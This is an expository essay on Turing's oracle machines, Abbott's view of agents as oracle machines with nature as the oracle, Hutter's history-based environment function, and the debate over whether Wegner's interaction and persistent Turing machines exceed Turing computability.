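# Agents as oracle machines with nature as the oracle

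## What is an oracle machine?

An oracle machine is an idealised computer that can put questions to an outside source, called the oracle, and use the answers. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced it in 1939, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, while studying problems that no ordinary computer can solve. He built it on a simpler model, the Turing machine. Logicians now use oracle machines to compare problems that ordinary computers cannot solve. In 2006 the computer scientist Russ Abbott wrote that an agent in the real world is like an oracle machine with nature as the oracle.

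### Turing machines

Turing described the simpler machine in 1936, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. He modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Based on its current state and the contents of that square, a fixed table of rules determines what it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. One of Turing's first examples uses only four states to print 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving a blank square after each digit.

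Turing argued that machines this simple can do anything a person can do by following rules. A person can take in only so many symbols at once (nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number) and has only finitely many distinguishable states of mind, so any longer operation must break down into small steps that can be listed in a table. This claim is now called the Church–Turing thesis, after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who had reached an equivalent definition by another route. Nobody can prove it outright, because "following rules" is an informal notion. Still, the logician Robert Soare (2008) reports in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability* that Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's version immediately, though he never accepted Church's.

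A function is computable if some Turing machine, started with any input on its tape, eventually stops with the function's value written there. A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some machine stops with the right answer on every input. A machine's table is a finite text, and Turing showed how to turn it into a whole number, so one machine can take another's description as input. Turing designed a universal machine that reads any such description and carries out its steps. The word "program" below means such a description.

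### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program p and input x, whether p eventually stops on x or runs forever. Running p on x answers the question only if p stops. If p is still running after a million steps, it may stop at the next step or never.

No Turing machine solves the halting problem. If a Turing machine H did, we could use it to build another machine, D, which takes a program p as input and uses H to determine whether p stops when given itself as input. D loops for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". D is also a Turing machine, so it has a description, d, which it can take as input. If D stops on d, H must have output "runs for ever", and if D runs for ever on d, H must have output "stops". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

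Many authors credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) gathers examples. Turing's paper does not state the theorem in those words. He was interested in machines that print digits for ever, and he proved that no machine can tell whether a given machine will print infinitely many digits (he called those that do "circle-free"), and that none can tell whether a given machine will ever print a 0. The halting theorem follows easily from the second result. If we rewrite a machine so that it stops as soon as it prints a 0 and loops wherever it would otherwise have stopped, a test for halting on the rewritten machine would show whether the original ever prints a 0.

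Turing derived the second result from the first by supposing there were a machine R that could tell whether any given machine ever prints a 0. For any machine M, let M₁ be the same machine with its first 0 replaced by another symbol, M₂ the same with its first two 0s replaced, and so on. A machine G could then apply R to M, M₁, M₂ and the rest in turn, printing a 0 whenever R finds a machine that never prints one. Applying R to G would show whether G ever prints a 0. If it never does, every machine in the series prints a 0, so M prints infinitely many. The same method works for 1s, and the two tests together would decide whether M is circle-free, which no machine can do. R therefore cannot exist, but Turing could still reason in detail about what someone could do with it. An oracle machine is defined by this kind of supposition.

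### Turing's oracle

Turing's 1936 paper already describes one kind of machine that depends on something outside itself. It distinguishes automatic machines, whose table determines every move, from choice machines, whose table leaves some moves open. At an open move, a choice machine cannot continue until an external operator makes a choice. The choice is arbitrary, so the operator cannot be wrong. Turing had axiomatic systems in mind, where several steps of a proof may be permissible at the same point, and he put choice machines aside after a few lines.

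An oracle's answers are true. Turing's 1939 paper came out of his doctoral work under Church at Princeton. It dealt with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that every system of logic of a certain kind leaves some truths unproved. Turing studied what happens when one keeps adding new axioms to fill the gaps. He also defined a class of problems he called number-theoretic, which concern statements of the form "for every natural number x there is a natural number y such that φ(x, y) = 0", where φ is a function that a simple kind of program can calculate. He showed that the Riemann hypothesis can take this form.

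Turing then imagined some unspecified means of solving all such problems, "a kind of oracle as it were". The new machine has a table of rules like any other, plus one special state for which the table has no entry. When the machine enters that state with a statement marked on its tape, the oracle sends it to one state if the statement is true and to another if it is false. This takes a single move, however hard the statement is to decide, and the machine then goes back to following its table.

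Turing added only one thing about the oracle's nature, that it "cannot be a machine". This follows from his earlier theorem, because he had just shown that deciding number-theoretic statements is equivalent to deciding whether ordinary machines are circle-free, which no machine can do. Soare suggests a simpler motive: if the oracle were a machine, a programmer could build it into the program and wouldn't need an oracle.

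Turing used oracle machines for exactly one proof, which shows that this oracle lets a machine solve more problems but still leaves some unsolvable. If an oracle machine could decide whether any given oracle machine prints infinitely many digits, another could go through all the machines that do and print, as its n-th digit, the opposite of the n-th machine's n-th digit. This second machine would itself be on the list, say at place K, so its K-th digit would have to be the opposite of itself. That is impossible, so no machine with this oracle can decide which oracle machines print infinitely many digits.

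Turing's proposal takes up half a page, according to Soare (2016), in *Turing Reducibility*. It contains no physics, and Turing did not suggest that anything in the world might behave like his oracle. Later expositions mostly follow him. *Turing Reductions* calls an oracle machine "just a mathematical concept". The article *Alan Turing* likewise allows that the oracle is simply a mathematical tool, though it also mentions a reading that connects the oracle with the human intuition used to see that an unprovable sentence is true. Neither reading makes the oracle something a machine could experiment on.

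### Computing relative to an oracle

Turing never returned to oracle machines after he began codebreaking work in 1939. In 1944 the American mathematician Emil Post used them to rank problems by difficulty. Problem A is computable relative to problem B, written A ≤ᴛ B, if some Turing machine with an oracle for B correctly answers every instance of A. In that sense A is no harder than B, and the comparison makes sense even when no Turing machine without an oracle can solve either problem.

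Textbooks set up the machine in two ways, and the lecture slides *Oracles and relativization* (Mayr, 2023) describe both. In one, the machine writes its question on a second tape and enters a query state, and one step later the answer has replaced the question. In the other, the second tape is read-only and holds all the oracle's answers from the start, with a 1 at place x if the answer for x is yes and a 0 if it is no. The machine looks up x by moving along the tape to place x, which takes about x steps. The two versions compute the same functions and differ only in how long they take.

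Here is an example. Someone hands over a program P and wants to know whether there is any input at all on which P stops. Running P on input 0, then on input 1, and so on is hopeless, because P may get stuck on input 0 and yet stop on input 1. Suppose, then, that a machine has an oracle for the halting problem. Asking the oracle about each input in turn is better, but if P never stops on anything, the questioning never ends. The solution is to put the search inside the question:

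1. From P, write a new program Q that ignores its own input and works in rounds. In round n, Q runs P for n steps on each of the inputs 0 to n.
2. Make Q stop as soon as any of these runs stops. If P stops on input 17 after 4,000 steps, Q will find out in round 4,000. If P stops on no input, Q runs for ever.
3. Ask the oracle whether Q stops, and pass on the answer.

One query settles a question about infinitely many inputs, and the machine only has to write Q down, not run it. The same method works for any problem whose yes-cases a machine could list given unlimited time. Logicians call such a set of yes-cases computably enumerable, and Mayr gives the general result that every such set is computable relative to the halting problem. Post asked whether any of these sets is unsolvable but strictly easier than the halting problem. Albert Muchnik in 1956 and Richard Friedberg in 1957 showed that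 some are.

An oracle computation that halts has made only finitely many queries, since it has finitely many steps and each query uses at least one. Post made this point in 1944, and it matters when the oracle is supposed to be something in the world. It follows that the result depends on only a finite part of the oracle, which Soare treats as central to the theory. If two oracles give the same answers to the machine's queries, the machine does the same thing with both, however much they differ elsewhere.

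A computable oracle adds no new computable functions. If some Turing machine can produce the oracle's answers, an ordinary program can run that machine instead of querying the oracle and compute the same function, though perhaps much more slowly. So an outside source extends what a machine can compute only if no Turing machine could produce the same answers.

### Advice

Advice is a more limited kind of outside help. It is a string given to a machine along with its input, and it depends only on the input's length, so every input of length 20 comes with the same string. The machine does not choose a question. Advice is still surprisingly strong, because the string does not have to be computable.

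The standard example uses inputs that are rows of marks. Number all programs, and let a row of n marks stand for the question whether the n-th program stops on a blank tape. No machine can answer all of these questions without advice, since that would solve the halting problem. But there is only one row of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough. The machine reads the bit for length n, which is 1 if the n-th program stops and 0 if it does not.

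That can look like cheating, because the advice is the answer. A second example is harder to dismiss. Take all 2ⁿ programs that are exactly n binary digits long. The advice is how many of them stop on a blank tape, a number that fits into n + 1 bits. The machine runs all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. For programs of length 20, 21 bits settle more than a million halting questions, though the wait may be astronomically long.

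Turing had come close to this in 1936. He considered an uncomputable sequence of 0s and 1s that records which machines are circle-free, and observed that, as far as anyone knew, any given number of its digits could perhaps be calculated, but "not by a uniform process". For any finite stretch of an uncomputable sequence, some program has that stretch built in and can print it. No single program works for every length, and advice supplies the part that changes with the length. Complexity theorists classify problems by how much advice they need, and these classes are also a natural measure of what a machine can get from a physical experiment.

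### What the textbook oracle takes for granted

The definitions above give the oracle five properties that no laboratory instrument has.

- Its answers are instant. In the query-tape version they arrive in one step, whether the question is trivial or the Riemann hypothesis.
- They are correct. Post's account of reducibility, which Soare quotes, has the machine receive "the correct answer" on every occasion that the question comes up.
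- They are complete. Every question that the machine can write down has an answer, and the machine gets all of it.
- They are the same every time. The oracle is a fixed set or function, so a question repeated a million steps later gets the answer it got before.
- Asking has no effect on them. In Soare's definition the oracle tape is read-only, and nothing the machine does can alter a symbol on it.

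Soare relaxes some of these requirements. He counts a laptop with an internet connection as an oracle machine, with the web as an oracle too large or inconvenient to store inside the program, and he does not require the web to be uncomputable. In one of his examples, a trader's program fetches new prices every minute. The same query now gets different answers at different times, so Soare represents the outside world as a sequence of snapshots, one oracle for each moment, and lets the program consult the current one. This drops the requirement that the oracle stay constant but keeps the others. It works as long as the trader's own orders don't move the price. If they do, the next snapshot depends on what the program has already done, and no sequence fixed in advance can represent that.

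## What does it mean to call nature an agent's oracle?

An agent is a program that repeatedly acts on an environment, observes the result and keeps a memory between exchanges. One example is a trading program whose orders move prices. In *If a tree casts a shadow is it telling the time?*, Abbott mentions that open models of computation include oracle machines, and he later compares agents to oracle machines in a single sentence of his conclusion. He does not define what counts as a query or an answer, and he proves nothing about the comparison. Most of the paper is an argument about what computation is, and that argument explains why he thinks an agent needs an outside source.

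### Computation as a fixed process

A tree's shadow moves across the ground whether or not anyone is there, but Abbott argues that it tells the time only when someone uses its position to keep track of the day. He thinks the same is true of every computation. A balance scale compares two weights when we use it for that, but not when we use it as a stand for flower pots. If nobody understands a computer to be carrying out a piece of thinking, he considers it "just an arena within which electrons are moving about".

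Abbott then asks what a physical process must be like for us to use it this way. The philosopher Chris Eliasmith had defined computation as a series of rule-governed changes of state whose rules someone can alter. Abbott objects that a physical process follows the laws of nature, which nobody can alter. Loading a new program changes the contents of a computer's memory but not its processor, just as putting different objects on a scale doesn't change the scale. He therefore describes computation as a fixed process running in a contingent environment, meaning one that could have been different. What counts as the process and what counts as the environment depend on what we are looking at. A processor's environment is the memory with the program in it, and a running program's environment is its input.

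An oracle machine has the same division, between a fixed table of rules and an oracle that anyone can swap for another. Soare makes a related point by treating a program as a function that takes an oracle and returns an output. A Turing machine that consults no oracle is then a constant function, because its output is the same whatever the oracle contains. He adds that constant functions are useful in calculus, but that no one would spend weeks studying them.

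People usually take the Church–Turing thesis as a claim about which functions a machine can compute. Abbott points out that the proofs linking Turing machines to rival definitions work by translating each program of one kind into a program of the other. In his view, the proofs show that the definitions are equivalent as programming languages, and computing functions is only one use of a program. His own version of the thesis is that a thought process is rigorous only if someone could, in principle, write it as software. Unlike the original, this version doesn't separate the problems a machine can solve from those no machine can. But it is enough for his argument, because an agent and a sealed-off computer can run exactly the same programs, so any difference between them must come from what reaches the program while it runs.

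### Open and closed programs

Physicists call a system closed if no energy crosses its boundary and open if some does. Living things are open and survive on energy from outside. Abbott draws the same distinction for information. A program that gets all its input at the start is closed, while an agent is open because it takes in more as it runs. His model is the persistent Turing machine of the computer scientists Dina Goldin and Peter Wegner, which keeps the contents of one tape between inputs. Goldin and Wegner claimed that such machines are more expressive than Turing machines, and a long debate followed. Abbott thinks that which functions an agent can compute is the wrong question, and he proposes to measure an agent by the results it achieves.

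Abbott's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Under the usual scoring, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so a program written for one round will defect. Against a copy of itself, it will get 1 point. If the game goes on round after round, Abbott writes, the best program will cooperate indefinitely, presumably by some variant of tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move). Each copy then gets 3 points a round.

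The example changes two things at once. Going from one round to many makes it a different game, and repetition does not guarantee cooperation: two programs that always defect will get 1 point a round for ever, and neither can gain by switching alone. It is fairer to keep the number of rounds fixed and vary only whether a program takes any notice of its opponent's moves. Over ten rounds the scores are:

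| Program | Against one that always defects | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 30 |
| Always defects | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 |

The two programs that ignore their opponent each do badly in one column. Tit-for-tat does about as well as the better of the two in each column, and it only has to remember one move. Any computer could run all three programs, so tit-for-tat's advantage comes entirely from observation. This example supports Abbott's point better than his own version does.

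### Looking upwards and downwards

An agent's results depend on its environment, and Abbott thinks nobody yet knows how to describe a realistic one. In every model of computation he knows, the environment is a simple arrangement of symbols, such as a tape or a grid. The real environment is harder to describe because new kinds of entity can appear in it, which people manage to notice and deal with, and because nobody knows whether there is a lowest level of building blocks that make up everything else. He calls these the difficulties of looking upwards and looking downwards. The journal version, *If a Tree Casts a Shadow is it Telling the Time?*, puts more emphasis on entities, and its abstract adds that they give nature a way to preserve structure over time.

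The examples are in Abbott's *Emergence Explained*, a longer paper from the same period. They show the difficulty of looking downwards, which is that something that matters may happen below whatever level a modeller chooses as the bottom. Abbott imagines a model of a communication line with unbreakable encryption, in which the line is secure. Someone inside could still leak secrets by timing messages, whatever their contents, to spell out Morse code, and the model misses this because it leaves out timing. He also imagines a plant species that evolves bark to keep out an insect. The insect evolves a way to bore through the bark, the plant produces a toxin, and the insect evolves a defence against the toxin. A simulation would need a great deal of plant and insect biochemistry to produce these adaptations by itself. Geckos climb walls using the weak attraction between molecules, so a model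 in which lizards might discover this ability would need quantum physics.

Abbott uses the Game of Life to illustrate looking upwards. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns persist, such as the glider, a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. The rules apply only to single cells, so a glider makes no difference to how they operate. Abbott wrote that nobody knew how to build agents inside such a system that would notice a glider coming and duck, though people constantly spot and exploit new patterns of this kind, and a market economy depends on their doing so.

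We can still call nature an oracle, because the definition allows any set or function as an oracle, including one that nobody can describe. We therefore don't need a model of whatever produces the answers. We do need a fixed set of symbols for writing questions and answers, and this brings back the difficulty of looking downwards. Choosing the symbols means choosing a level, and what happens below that level may never show up in the answers. For example, if a guard watching the encrypted line records only the text of each message, the records will be the same with or without the leak. If the guard also records the time of each message, the leak becomes visible.

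New entities are less of a problem for the definition. A glider is a pattern in cells that an agent could already observe, so it requires no new symbols. The agent's program has to find the pattern, which may be very hard, but the oracle doesn't change.

### Treating an environment as an oracle

An oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. A lamp with a single button that switches it on and off in turn can be an oracle if each question includes everything that has happened so far. If the lamp is off at first, "What happens if I press the button for the third time?" always has the same answer, which is that the light comes on. "What happens if I press the button?" can't be the only question, because the first press turns the lamp on and the second turns it off.

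A definition along these lines comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theory of ideally intelligent agents. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets it up, agent and environment take turns in cycles. In cycle k the agent chooses an action aₖ on the basis of its history, which is the sequence of its actions and observations so far. The environment then returns an observation oₖ. The environment is a function q that determines each observation from the history and the latest action:

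oₖ = q(a₁o₁ a₂o₂ … aₖ₋₁oₖ₋₁ aₖ)

This function is an oracle in the textbook sense. Its questions are finite strings, and each has one answer, fixed from the start, however much memory the environment has. This holds even for the trader whose orders move the price, because the price after selling at ten o'clock and the price after holding on are answers to two different questions, and q contains both. Soare's snapshots provided a separate oracle for each moment, whereas q is a single oracle with one answer for each history.

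If the environment is deterministic, we can shorten the questions. The actions then determine the observations, as Hutter notes, so a question only needs to list the actions. For the lamp, the number of presses is enough. Where chance plays a part, he replaces q with a probability distribution over functions of the same kind. We can picture someone drawing q at random before the agent starts and never changing it. In this sense, even a noisy environment is a fixed oracle, although the agent does not know which one.

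*A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021) defines an oracle as a function that takes the program's output and the current environment, and returns an input for the program and a new environment. One such oracle measures a position. Another turns a device through some number of steps, and may return OK or NotOK to show whether the turn seems to have worked. This definition is equivalent to Hutter's function q. If we start from a known environment and feed in an agent's actions one after another, the last input the oracle returns is q's answer. To get an oracle from q, we can treat the whole history as the environment's state.

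The history function also answers most of an objection in *Interactive Computing*, a book chapter on programs that exchange information with their surroundings. The chapter calls Bertil Ekdahl's claim that oracle machines can simulate such programs a fallacy. It argues that an oracle contains specific information, such as which numbers belong to a set, so a machine can only receive from it, while an interactive program also affects its surroundings. But when the questions are histories, each question includes the machine's effect on its surroundings. The chapter adds that an oracle machine expects all its input at the start and succeeds only if it stops. This is true of a single computation, but an agent can run one computation per cycle, each stopping with the next action as its output, and the cycles can go on forever.

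Some agents don't query their oracle. *Agency and the physics of numbers* (2018) models an agent as a modified version of Turing's choice machine, which waits at certain points for an outside operator to choose. In the modified version, an oracle occasionally writes a symbol on the square that the machine is scanning, and other agents don't learn the symbol until the machine reports it. The symbol is more like an unprompted sensor reading than the result of an experiment. This model still fits Hutter's cycles if we count waiting as an action.

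The history function q does all this, but calling nature an oracle on histories doesn't by itself restrict what nature is like. Each question contains the one before it, so an agent never asks the same question twice and can never get two different answers to the same question. Any sequence of observations therefore fits some q. A scientist who repeats an experiment also assumes that q depends only on how the apparatus is set up, and not on the rest of the history, such as last week's weather.

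### What an agent is free to ask

An oracle machine can query q more freely than an agent can, even when both face the same q. We can picture q as a tree that branches at every action. An oracle machine may ask about any point on the tree, in any order. It can ask what happens if it presses the button first, and then what happens if it waits first, though no single history contains both. An agent follows one path from the root, and each new question has to be its own history with one more action added. If there are ten possible actions and nothing happens by chance, the tree contains a million sequences of six actions, but after six cycles an agent has only six answers, all from the same path.

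For example, a lock might have a three-digit code, with all codes from 000 to 999 equally likely, and jam permanently after one wrong try. If the first try is right, q returns "open". If it is wrong, q returns "jammed" for that try and every later one. An oracle machine can query q on a history in which the first try is 000, then on one in which the first try is 001, and so on. Each query is about a different history, so it doesn't affect the answers to the others. The machine can therefore find the code with at most 999 queries, because only one code is left after 999 wrong ones.

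An agent can ask only one of these questions. Its chance of opening the lock is 1 in 1,000, and a better program or a faster computer wouldn't improve that chance, because nothing the agent can observe beforehand is related to the code. After a wrong try, 999 codes remain possible, but the agent already knows the answer to every question it can still ask.

The result depends on whether the lock jams. If it never jams, the agent still cannot ask about a different first try, but each later try has the same result it would have had as the first. The agent therefore loses nothing by being confined to one path, and opens the lock within 1,000 tries. If the lock jams after the third wrong try, the agent's chance of opening it is 3 in 1,000. A reset, which is the power to return an environment to its starting state, would remove this handicap. The agent could try 000, reset the lock, try 001, and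 so on, getting every answer that the oracle machine gets.

Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, finds a similar contrast in programs that call on AI systems. The oracle here is the AI system rather than the environment, so the roles differ from Abbott's. A stationary oracle, in Wang's terms, responds to the same query with the same probabilities every time, so the program can usually recover from a bad response by querying again. An AI system that can change files or databases may cause what Wang calls goal loss, where the program can no longer reach its goal unless it can return to an earlier state. If every route to the goal carries this risk, there can be a limit on how well the program does the task, and further queries do not raise that limit. For an agent facing the jamming lock, the limit is a success rate of 1 in 1,000.

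### Oracles in everyday computing

The idea that oracle machines describe real computing predates Abbott's paper. In 1992 the logician Solomon Feferman argued that computability relative to an oracle matters much more in practice than computability without one. He also complained that theorists who ranked unsolvable problems had moved the subject further from actual computation. According to *Practical intractability* (Nayebi, 2012), he connected oracles to actual computing because engineers build hardware and software in modules. A programmer who needs a square root calls a built-in function without looking inside it, and in that sense the function serves as an oracle.

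Several people had suggested to Feferman that interactive computing was another example. He agreed in a footnote that the comparison was apt, but added, in a line that Nayebi quotes, "I don't see how to state the relationship more precisely". The history function is one way to state it. Feferman's own example is an easier case than the lock, because a program can call a square-root function on any number, in any order, and no call affects a later one. Apart from being computable, the function behaves much like a textbook oracle.

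Soare went further in *Turing oracle machines, online computing, and three displacements in computability theory* (2009), which argues that oracle machines and online computing are more important to the subject than plain Turing machines. For him, a plain machine models the batch processing of the 1960s, when people handed in punched cards and collected the printout a few hours later. A laptop that consults the web during a computation needs the oracle model. Nayebi credits Soare with the precise statement that Feferman could not find. The oracle model seems right for looking things up, where the query leaves the database unchanged. It doesn't cover a program whose queries change what it is asking about, and Nayebi thinks the theory of interactive computing still has important gaps.

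One of Soare's examples is closer to Abbott's agents: a robot that finds its way through a maze by learning from its mistakes and revising its map. Soare treats this as a series of guesses that may settle on the right answer, and connects it to oracles through a theorem called the Limit Lemma. Suppose we want to know whether a program stops. We guess that it runs forever, start running it, and change the guess if it stops. For any program, the guess changes at most once and is eventually right. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because we can't always tell whether the current guess is final. According to the Limit Lemma, the functions that a computable series of guesses eventually gets right are exactly those that a machine can compute with an oracle for some computably enumerable set.

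The robot fits this lemma only loosely. The lemma's guesses come from computation alone, whereas the robot revises its map based on what it encounters. The robot can also usually back out of a dead end, and it would learn less from its mistakes if some corridors had trapdoors.

### Does a bacterium process information?

Abbott's examples of agents raise a difficulty for his account of computation. One of the simplest is bacteria that swim towards nutrients. He writes that each individual extracts information from its environment and processes it to help find energy, and that evolution also extracts information and encodes it in DNA as the program that individuals use. But bacteria were swimming towards food long before anyone existed to use them as tools for thought. If a process is a computation only when it expresses someone's thinking, it is hard to see in what sense those bacteria were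 processing information or running a program.

He could reply that processing information is different from computing. This would be easier to accept if he defined information processing, but he defines only computation, even though his paper opens by noting that the editors of a new journal had left "information processing" undefined. The distinction is also hard to maintain because he defines an agent as something that embodies a program and describes programs as thoughts that people have externalised. He could also reply that a bacterium runs a program only in the sense that a biologist can describe it that way. That works well enough for the shadow of a tree, but it fits badly with measuring agents by results, because whether the bacterium finds food does not depend on how anyone describes it.

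*Emergence Explained* contains the start of a better answer. Abbott observes that many programs, such as those in cars, run without anyone watching, and that a program's job is to shape what a physical device does. We can apply this to the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It follows a nutrient by comparing the present concentration with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and it swims for longer in one direction when the concentration is rising. Its next move depends on its history, as in Hutter's definition of an agent, and this would be true even if nobody had ever observed it.

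That condition alone is too broad, because the movement of a balance scale also depends on what has happened to it. Unlike the scale, the bacterium gets more food by responding as it does, and natural selection has preserved the mechanism for that reason. In this sense, a bacterium can reasonably be said to process information. This sense rests on Abbott's idea of results achieved. Neither it nor the comparison with an oracle machine depends on his claim that computation is externalised thought.

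The bacterium shows that the comparison is too strong in one respect. Abbott concludes that every agent has the computing capability of a Turing machine, but *E. coli* has a memory of a few seconds and nothing like an unlimited tape. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper comes much closer to a Turing machine.

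## Does contact with the world let an agent compute more than a Turing machine?

Abbott set aside the question of which functions an agent can compute, but it dominated the debate over Wegner's work. Wegner (1997) started that debate with *Why Interaction Is More Powerful than Algorithms*. He called a Turing machine that can exchange input and output with its surroundings while it computes an "interaction machine", and he claimed that no ordinary Turing machine can reproduce an interaction machine's behaviour.

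His formal argument is that no finite tape can hold an interaction machine's input, because whoever supplies the input can always add more. A Turing machine, by contrast, starts with a finite input on its tape. This obstacle is weaker than it looks because, as *Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation* (2007) points out, a Turing machine can turn an endless sequence of symbols into another endless sequence by working on one finite part at a time. Each output symbol appears after finitely many steps, so it depends on only a finite part of the input.

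Wegner also claimed that a program that outputs whatever it receives behaves more richly than a Turing machine, because it can mimic any Turing machine that supplies its input. He compared it to someone who can't play chess but faces two masters at once and copies each master's moves onto the other board. The masters are really playing each other, so the novice will win one game and lose the other, or draw both. Wegner admitted that interaction is "entirely dependent on external resources", and this program depends on them completely because, like a cable, it only passes on what it receives.

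Wegner also appealed to Turing's oracle machines, which can compute more than machines without an oracle. But an oracle adds this power only if it is uncomputable, so the appeal works only if something in the environment is uncomputable. Wegner's article doesn't establish that.

### Persistent Turing machines

Interaction machines come in many varieties, and Wegner's article describes them loosely. The persistent Turing machine is an exact version of the simplest variety, which has one stream of inputs. Goldin and Wegner (1998), in *Persistence as a Form of Interaction*, introduced it. The fullest treatment is *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004), by Goldin, Scott Smolka and colleagues. The machine has a read-only input tape, a work tape, and a write-only output tape, and it operates in rounds:

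1. An input string arrives on the input tape. The output tape is blank.
2. The machine follows its table of rules from the starting state, as any Turing machine would. It can read the work tape and write on it.
3. When the machine stops, the string on the output tape is its output for the round.
4. The next input replaces the old one and the output tape goes blank again. The work tape stays as it was.

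Each round is an ordinary computation. We can therefore sum up the machine in a computable function f, which takes an input i and the current work tape w, and returns an output o and a new work tape w′:

f(i, w) = (o, w′)

If a round never ends, as Erkens explains in *The Turing machine model extended with interaction*, the definition puts the machine permanently in a special state and assigns it a special output in every later round. This output exists only in the mathematical description, because a machine that could always print it when a round was going to run forever would solve the halting problem.

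A simple answering machine shows what the work tape is for. It accepts three commands: record a message, play all messages, and erase them.

| Round | Input | Output | Work tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | play | no messages | empty |
| 2 | record "Ann rang" | ok | Ann rang |
| 3 | play | Ann rang | Ann rang |
| 4 | record "Bob rang" | ok | Ann rang; Bob rang |
| 5 | play | Ann rang; Bob rang | Ann rang; Bob rang |
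| 6 | erase | ok | empty |

The command "play" has three different results, so the output isn't a function of the current input. It is a function of all the inputs so far, and an ordinary program can compute it by starting with an empty work tape and applying f to each input in turn. *Computation Environments, An Interactive Semantics for Turing Machines* (2012) makes the same distinction: persistent machines go beyond functions of a single string, but they don't compute any uncomputable function of strings. We dealt with the lamp in the same way, by putting its whole history into the question, though here the history is on the agent's side of the exchange.

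Goldin, Smolka and colleagues also considered machines they called amnesic, whose work tape goes blank after every round, and proved them less expressive than persistent ones. An amnesic answering machine would have to respond to "play" in round 3 exactly as it did in round 1. Letting it choose between several outputs wouldn't help, because if it could output "Ann rang" in round 3, it could also do so in round 1, before Ann had rung.

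This result is sound, but it compares machines that keep their memory between inputs with machines that don't. It bears on Turing machines only if we assume a Turing machine loses everything it has written after answering one question. The 2004 paper also proposes that persistent machines capture all of the informal idea of sequential interactive computation. Like the Church–Turing thesis, that proposal can't be proved outright.

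### The recorded tape

In an early critique, *Why Church's thesis still holds* (1998), Prasse and Rittgen objected that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the one that Church, Turing and others had established. If so, Wegner could be right about computability as he defines it without having refuted Church's thesis.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) raise a more concrete objection in *Are there new models of computation?*. They imagine someone teaching a computer by typing at a teletype, while a recorder punches every keystroke into paper tape. At the end of the computer's working life, a second computer with the same starting program reads the tape, goes through the same states and produces the same outputs. They therefore consider the difference between typed input and tape input essentially trivial, and note that engineers have long tested systems this way.

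Cockshott and Michaelson also show how to turn an ordinary Turing machine into a persistent one. They start with a machine that has separate input, work and output tapes, and change every rule that sends it to its halting state so that it returns to its starting state instead. After finishing one answer, the machine now reads more input, with its earlier work still on the work tape. This makes it a persistent Turing machine, but it is still a Turing machine, though one that never halts. They conclude that persistent machines are a subclass of Turing machine programs.

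Goldin and Wegner (2002), in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, had already replied to the tape argument with the example of a car that drives itself home from work. A program that worked out all the steering signals before setting off would need a map of every pothole and grain of sand, a forecast of every gust of wind, and the future movements of every pedestrian. A program with a camera can respond to these things as they come up. If an earlier video replaced the camera feed, the car would probably crash, because what the camera records depends on how the car has steered. A tape of today's drive lets another computer repeat today's calculations, but it doesn't exist until the drive is over, and it can't be used to steer the car home tomorrow.

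That is a good reply to the word "trivial", but it doesn't establish their larger conclusion that interaction solves problems no algorithm can solve. They argue that planning the whole drive in advance would require human actions to be predictable, and that believing they are predictable amounts to fatalism. But the car would need a camera even if everything in the town, pedestrians included, followed a simple computable rule. Without one, it would still run into people because it wouldn't know where they were standing when it set off. The camera supplies that information, and the program that succeeds with it is an ordinary program.

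Cockshott and Michaelson grant that Wegner's distinction has some practical validity if it means that input lets a computer hold more information than its startup program contains. They consider a computer with a blank disk and a startup chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, about half a million. They measure the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. If the program on the chip never reads any input, everything it writes to the disk and sends out can contain only about 2¹⁹ bits of information, however big the disk is and however long the program runs. If the computer is connected to a keyboard or a network, the disk can fill up with information from outside.

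### A wider class of behaviours or of functions?

The two sides often measured different things. Goldin and Wegner (1998) follow the computer scientist Robin Milner in defining expressiveness by what an observer can distinguish. Wegner and Goldin use the same standard in *Mathematical Models of Interactive Computing* (1999), counting two machines as equivalent if they have the same observable behaviour.

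A broken answering machine might respond "ok" to a new message without storing it. An observer who gets only one round with each machine, starting from an empty tape, can't tell it from a working one with any command. With two rounds, they can record a message and try to play it back. If the fault appears only after a hundred messages, they need more than a hundred rounds. A machine that forgets everything between rounds has no faults of this kind, so an observer can learn everything about its behaviour from single rounds. By this standard, persistent machines do have a wider range of behaviours.

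Persistence adds nothing by the older standard, which compares machines by the functions from finite strings to finite strings that they can compute. To impress Cockshott and Michaelson, a new model would have to solve some problem that Turing machines can't, or at least make progress on one (for instance, by always reaching an answer where a Turing machine is sure to stop only if the answer is yes). Someone would also have to be able to build it. No persistent machine passes this test on its own, because each of its rounds is an ordinary computation.

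In *Expressiveness of interactive computing*, a message to a mailing list, Wegner (1999) wrote that expressiveness is relative to an environment and isn't an absolute power to transform inputs into outputs. This notion is reasonable and close to Abbott's idea of measuring agents by results. But it makes the 1997 article's title misleading, since most readers would take "more powerful than algorithms" as a claim about functions.

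Goldin and Wegner's 2002 paper also gives a counting argument: Turing machines have only countably many properties (they could be listed one after another), while an interaction machine has too many possible streams to list. But the relevant number is the number of machines, and there are only countably many persistent machines because each has a finite table of rules. The streams are uncountable because the inputs never end, and an ordinary Turing machine that copies an endless tape also has uncountably many possible streams.

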